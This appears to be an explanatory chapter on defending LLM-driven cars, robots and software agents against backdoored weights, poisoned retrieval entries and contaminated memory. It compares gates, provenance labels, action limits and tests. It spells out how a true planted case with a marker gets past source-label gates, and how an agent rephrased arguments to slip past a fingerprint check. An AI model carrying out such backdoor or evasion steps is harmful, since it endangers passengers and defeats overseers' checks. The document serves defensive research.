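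Further training might repair an altered model that is already installed. Jiao and colleagues tried three kinds of training against the word attack in HighwayEnv. Normal accuracy stayed at 100% throughout.

| Training | What the defender knows | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 100 |
| Random words and rewritten sentences added during fine-tuning | Nothing about the attack | 100 |
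| Further fine-tuning on a small clean dataset | That the model misbehaves, but not why | 58 |
| Fine-tuning on triggered inputs with correct answers | The trigger | 0 |

Unlike the other two, the random words belong to a situation in which the attacker has slipped poisoned examples into a developer's own dataset, and they made no difference. Clean fine-tuning removed less than half of the harm, and the experiment doesn't show whether more clean data would have removed the rest.

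Only training against the known trigger worked completely. But a builder who knows the trigger has simpler options, such as searching the database for the phrase or discarding the model. The result also applies only to that trigger, and a publisher could have trained in a second one.

### Outnumbering the planted record

A model that imitates its examples might ignore one bad example among many good ones. Jiao and colleagues put one planted example into the model's input, then added harmless ones to see whether the attack would stop. Two harmless examples were usually enough to stop it with PaLM 2, but the attack on GPT-3.5 still succeeded nearly every time with ten. Perhaps GPT-3.5 had learned to react to the attack's marker wherever it appeared, while PaLM 2 gave more weight to the pattern in most of the examples, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

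The source of the extra cases matters too. A builder who simply retrieved eleven cases instead of one would make the planted entries easier to find. The nuScenes database had 28 entries, three of them planted, so even a random choice of eleven would include a planted entry with probability

$$1 - \frac{17 \times 16 \times 15}{28 \times 27 \times 26} \approx 0.79.$$

When the system retrieved a single case, it found a planted one in only 35.5% of target scenes. With GPT-3.5, this version of the defence could therefore more than double the harm. Adding a fixed set of trusted examples to every input would avoid the problem.

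In *EvolvAttack*, Zou and colleagues tried the same idea by adding clean records to the memory of one screen-operating agent. A single batch had no lasting effect, because newer records soon displaced it and the attack returned to full strength. A continuous supply lowered the attack's average success rate, but the rate still reached about 50%. The agent did its ordinary work as well as before. Deleting every contaminated record once also failed, because the altered weights soon produced more.

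Repeated deletion might do better, but it requires a program that recognises the attacker's action in a record. A builder with such a program could also run it on the agent's output and block the action before it happens. In a car, though, the attacker's action might be "accelerate", which also appears in thousands of good records.

### Labels for origin and authority

Source tracking defends against attacks without needing to recognise them. Each piece of information carries a label that records where it came from and which decisions it may influence. The label stays attached as the information moves from a sensor or database into the model's input, the memory and finally a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on software agents, and in all eleven, information flowed somewhere it should not have.

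In a simple version, let $O(x)$ be the set of sources behind an item $x$ and $A(x)$ the set of decisions it may influence. If a program combines $x$ and $y$ into $z$, then

$$O(z) = O(x) \cup O(y), \qquad A(z) = A(x) \cap A(y).$$

When two items are combined, the result has all the sources of both and only the authority they share. This works well for ordinary programs, which combine few things at a time, but a language model combines everything in its input. For example, if a measured distance is allowed to influence only speed and a passenger's request only the destination, they share no authority, so a model that reads both is not allowed to decide anything.

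Two systems from September 2026 avoid the problem by not tracking labels inside the model. They check each action when the model proposes it.

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate between a software agent and its tools. Before the agent uses a tool, the gate makes two separate checks, one of which is whether anyone with authority has permitted the action. Permission must come from the operator's configuration or from an approval recorded by the host program. A statement in a document that the user has approved something does not count as permission. By default, an approval covers one exact set of arguments, lasts 30 minutes and allows three uses. If the agent changes the recipient of a message, it needs a new approval.

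For the second check, the gate records the files, web pages and tool results that the agent reads, and stores fingerprints of short stretches of their text. If the agent then tries to send some of that text across a protected boundary, the gate compares it with the stored fingerprints and applies the operator's rules for that source and destination. These decisions follow fixed rules, so an attacker can't use persuasive text to change them.

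AGATE also treats memory as a protected destination. If the agent tries to edit a protected memory file, the gate saves a draft, and the edit takes effect only when the operator approves it. This could interrupt the feedback in *EvolvAttack* if the operator noticed the extra command. The gate covers only the ordinary write and edit tools, so a shell command could change the same file without approval.

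The tests showed that the gate could miss an attack and also block legitimate work. In one scenario, the agent was supposed to delete emails permanently only if a standing approval existed, and an attacker had written a false approval into its memory. The gate refused the first attempt because of copied text. The agent then rephrased its arguments, the fingerprints no longer matched, and the request went through, though the deletion tool was a dummy. The gate also refused at least one request in six of eleven harmless file-processing tasks. Of the eight refusals, five blocked legitimate reuse of text, two came from confusion over file names, and one correctly applied the configured rule. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of these tasks failed as a result, or how long each decision took.

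### Labels lost between controls

When a builder connects several such checks, labels can be lost between them. In an example from Zheng and Yang, a policy check approves a transfer to a merchant, identified in the request by a short name. A conversion program then replaces the name with the attacker's bank account number and signs the result. The signature is valid and the type of transaction is permitted, but the final check has no record of the merchant that the first check approved.

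They also prove a general result about missing labels. Let $D$ be a decision that depends on some label, and let $q$ be a step that leaves the label out. Then there are two requests, $E$ and $E'$, for which

$$q(E) = q(E') \quad \text{but} \quad D(E) \neq D(E').$$

A processing step can make a request the system should permit look identical to one it should refuse. A later check can then only refuse both or risk accepting the wrong one.

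Systems can easily lose track of where information came from once it is in memory. The delivery robot stored "the footpath is closed" without recording that it had read this on a notice, so it could not later distinguish the notice from a message by its owner. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the same problem in ChatGPT, where a vulnerability let a malicious web page plant instructions in the memory meant for the user's own preferences. The app then sent later conversations to the attacker's server.

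CONTINUITY, Zheng and Yang's system, prevents such losses by requiring evidence for every change. A signed list links each field of a proposed action to its source and to a fingerprint of its exact value. A value from an untrusted source may fill a field only if a trusted checker has released that value for that field, within set bounds. For example, a checker might release an invoice amount if it is between 1 and 20,000 cents. If a program converts a name into an address, an independent directory must confirm the conversion. Ordinary steps, such as summarising, storing and retrieving a notice, can preserve or reduce its authority but never increase it.

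Zheng and Yang compared the full system with less complete sets of controls. The table shows how often a harmful action went through.

| Controls | Harmful effect (%) |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 100 |
| Policy check before conversion | 96.9 |
| Policy check with source labels | 84.4 |
| Permit for the exact final action | 81.3 |
| Policy check and permit | 65.6 |
| Full system | 0 |

Even when the checks at both ends worked correctly, nearly two-thirds of the attacks got through, because neither check covered the conversion between them. The full system completed all 700 harmless tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for approval. Its median delay, excluding model and network time, was about 7 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 10 centimetres.

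The zero result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 2,560 attacks are variations on only 32 faults in four kinds of task, and the test used no language model.

### A true entry from an accepted source

Neither system has run on a robot, but their rules suggest how a builder could label the information in the driving agent.

| Information | Origin | May influence |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an address | Passenger | Destination |
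| Distance to the stopped lorry | Camera and radar | Speed and lane |
| Words on a roadside sign | Scene, author unknown | Only what traffic law gives such a sign |
| Past case with the parked van | Accepted contributor | Choice of manoeuvre |
| Record the car wrote after an earlier drive | Car, plus every source it used | No more than those sources |

These labels would stop several of the attacks described earlier. Text on a sign directing the car to a furniture shop would have no authority over the destination, even if the car stored the text and retrieved it a week later. Only accepted contributors could add cases.

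BALD's knowledge attack could still work in the following way.

1. An accepted contributor submits a true case that contains the marker. The system confirms who sent it and that nobody has changed it since.
2. The car meets the matching scene and retrieves the case, with its label intact.
3. The altered model reads the marker and proposes acceleration.
4. The gate checks the sources. The camera may influence speed, and the past case may influence the choice of manoeuvre, so the gate permits the command.

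AGATE's text comparison would find nothing either, because the word "accelerate" isn't copied from the case, which recommended the safe manoeuvre. CONTINUITY doesn't verify that a trusted source is right, and even if it did, the entry would pass, because it is correct and becomes dangerous only in combination with the weights.

A stricter database format might help by removing the free text that can hold the marker. Each past case would reach the model as a few rounded numbers and a manoeuvre from a fixed list. The attacker would then need a marker made of permitted values, such as an unusual combination of distances, which might occur by chance in ordinary cases. The model would also lose any benefit it gets from written descriptions. Nobody has tested this trade-off against BALD.

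Even if the labels don't prevent the crash, they make it easier to investigate. The builder could use the log to find which case the model had read and who contributed it, then withdraw all of that person's entries at once.

### Checking the plan and limiting the action

Checking an action before it is carried out works regardless of what caused it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends this approach. The paper treats the model as untrusted, does not rule out a backdoor in the weights, and counts an attack as prevented if a monitor blocks the forbidden action in time. The monitor has to check every route to the motors. When Zheng and Yang left one alternative route unguarded, 24 of their 128 combinations of fault and task succeeded again.

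Plan checkers examine the model's plan before the robot carries it out. RoboGuard, a safety layer for robots controlled by language models, uses a separate, protected language model to turn general safety rules into precise constraints on the objects and places around the robot. A conventional program then compares the plan with the constraints and revises it if they conflict.

An action limit is simpler and acts later, on the command to the controller. For the driving agent, it could permit acceleration only if the free distance ahead, $d$, satisfies

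$$d > v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $\tau$ the delay before it brakes and $b$ its deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs about 23 metres. If the bin is 15 metres ahead, the limit rejects the command to accelerate without any knowledge of markers, databases or fine-tuning.

BALD's attacks should be vulnerable to such a limit, because they don't falsify what the car observes. In the HighwayEnv example, the correct figures of 1.2 and 4.2 seconds to collision were in the model's input, and one line of code that compared them would have rejected the harmful lane. (It would also have made the model unnecessary for that decision.)

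The limit fails if $d$ is wrong. If the perception program misses the bin and reports the next vehicle, 80 metres away, the check passes. RoboGuard has the same weakness because its constraints refer to objects in the robot's perceived world state. Liu and colleagues list the integrity of this world state among the less studied areas. A separate radar that supplied $d$ directly to the limit would help, since an attacker would then have to spoof the radar as well as carry out the rest of the attack.

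Some harms are also hard to write as limits. A rule against putting knives on beds exists only if somebody thought to write it, and delivering a parcel to the wrong house breaks no physical limit. The driving attack in *AgentPoison* was meant to cause a sudden stop, which many safety systems treat as the safe response. A limit on acceleration would not prevent the stop, and the car behind might brake too late.

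False stops are themselves a drawback. Suppose a car's checker examines two commands per second and wrongly rejects one in 10,000. The car would then brake for no reason about once every 83 minutes. A builder can loosen the rule to make these stops rarer, but the checker will then miss more real dangers. Plan checkers that use a language model also take time, and Liu and colleagues note that robots have little time for checks during operation.

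### Tests over long histories

Tests for a backdoor like the one in *EvolvAttack* need to let the agent's memory build up. Zou and colleagues argue that a memory prepared in advance by the tester would reveal almost nothing, even if it were realistic, because it wouldn't contain the attacker's action. The agent has to write its own records, keep them between tasks and meet the trigger repeatedly, so rarer triggers require longer tests.

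The robot's logs might contain the trigger, even though the builder doesn't know what it is. A memory can become contaminated in this way only after the robot has encountered the trigger, so the recordings should include that scene. A builder could copy a deployed robot's memory every week and replay the recorded scenes twice, once with the copied memory and once with an empty one. If the robot behaves dangerously with the copy but normally with the empty memory, its memory is part of the cause.

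This proposal is untested, and it would find the backdoor only after the robot had carried out the attack at least once. Useful memories are also supposed to change the robot's behaviour, so somebody would have to examine many harmless differences to find the dangerous ones.

### Which defences have faced all three parts

Jiao and colleagues tested only one defence, adding harmless cases, against the attack that needs altered weights, a planted entry and a particular scene. They started with the planted entry already in the model's input, so they tested whether the harmless cases could override the marker but left out the scene and the retrieval that normally come first.

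The deletion and dilution tests on *EvolvAttack* also involved three conditions, but they used a coloured patch on recorded screenshots instead of a physical scene. AGATE's tests used ordinary models without backdoors. CONTINUITY's design assumes a hostile model, which allows for altered weights, but its tests inserted the harmful proposals directly. None of the sources described here reports testing a plan checker or an action limit against a three-part attack.

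The missing experiment would need little new equipment. BALD already includes simulated scenes with a bin in the road. A researcher could run the knowledge attack there in a closed loop, with the car moving, for all eight combinations of clean and altered parts, each with and without an automatic brake. The attacked runs would show how often the brake prevented a collision, and the clean runs how often it stopped the car unnecessarily. A second round, in which the attacker knew how the brake worked and could move the bin, would test the protection's reliability more fairly.
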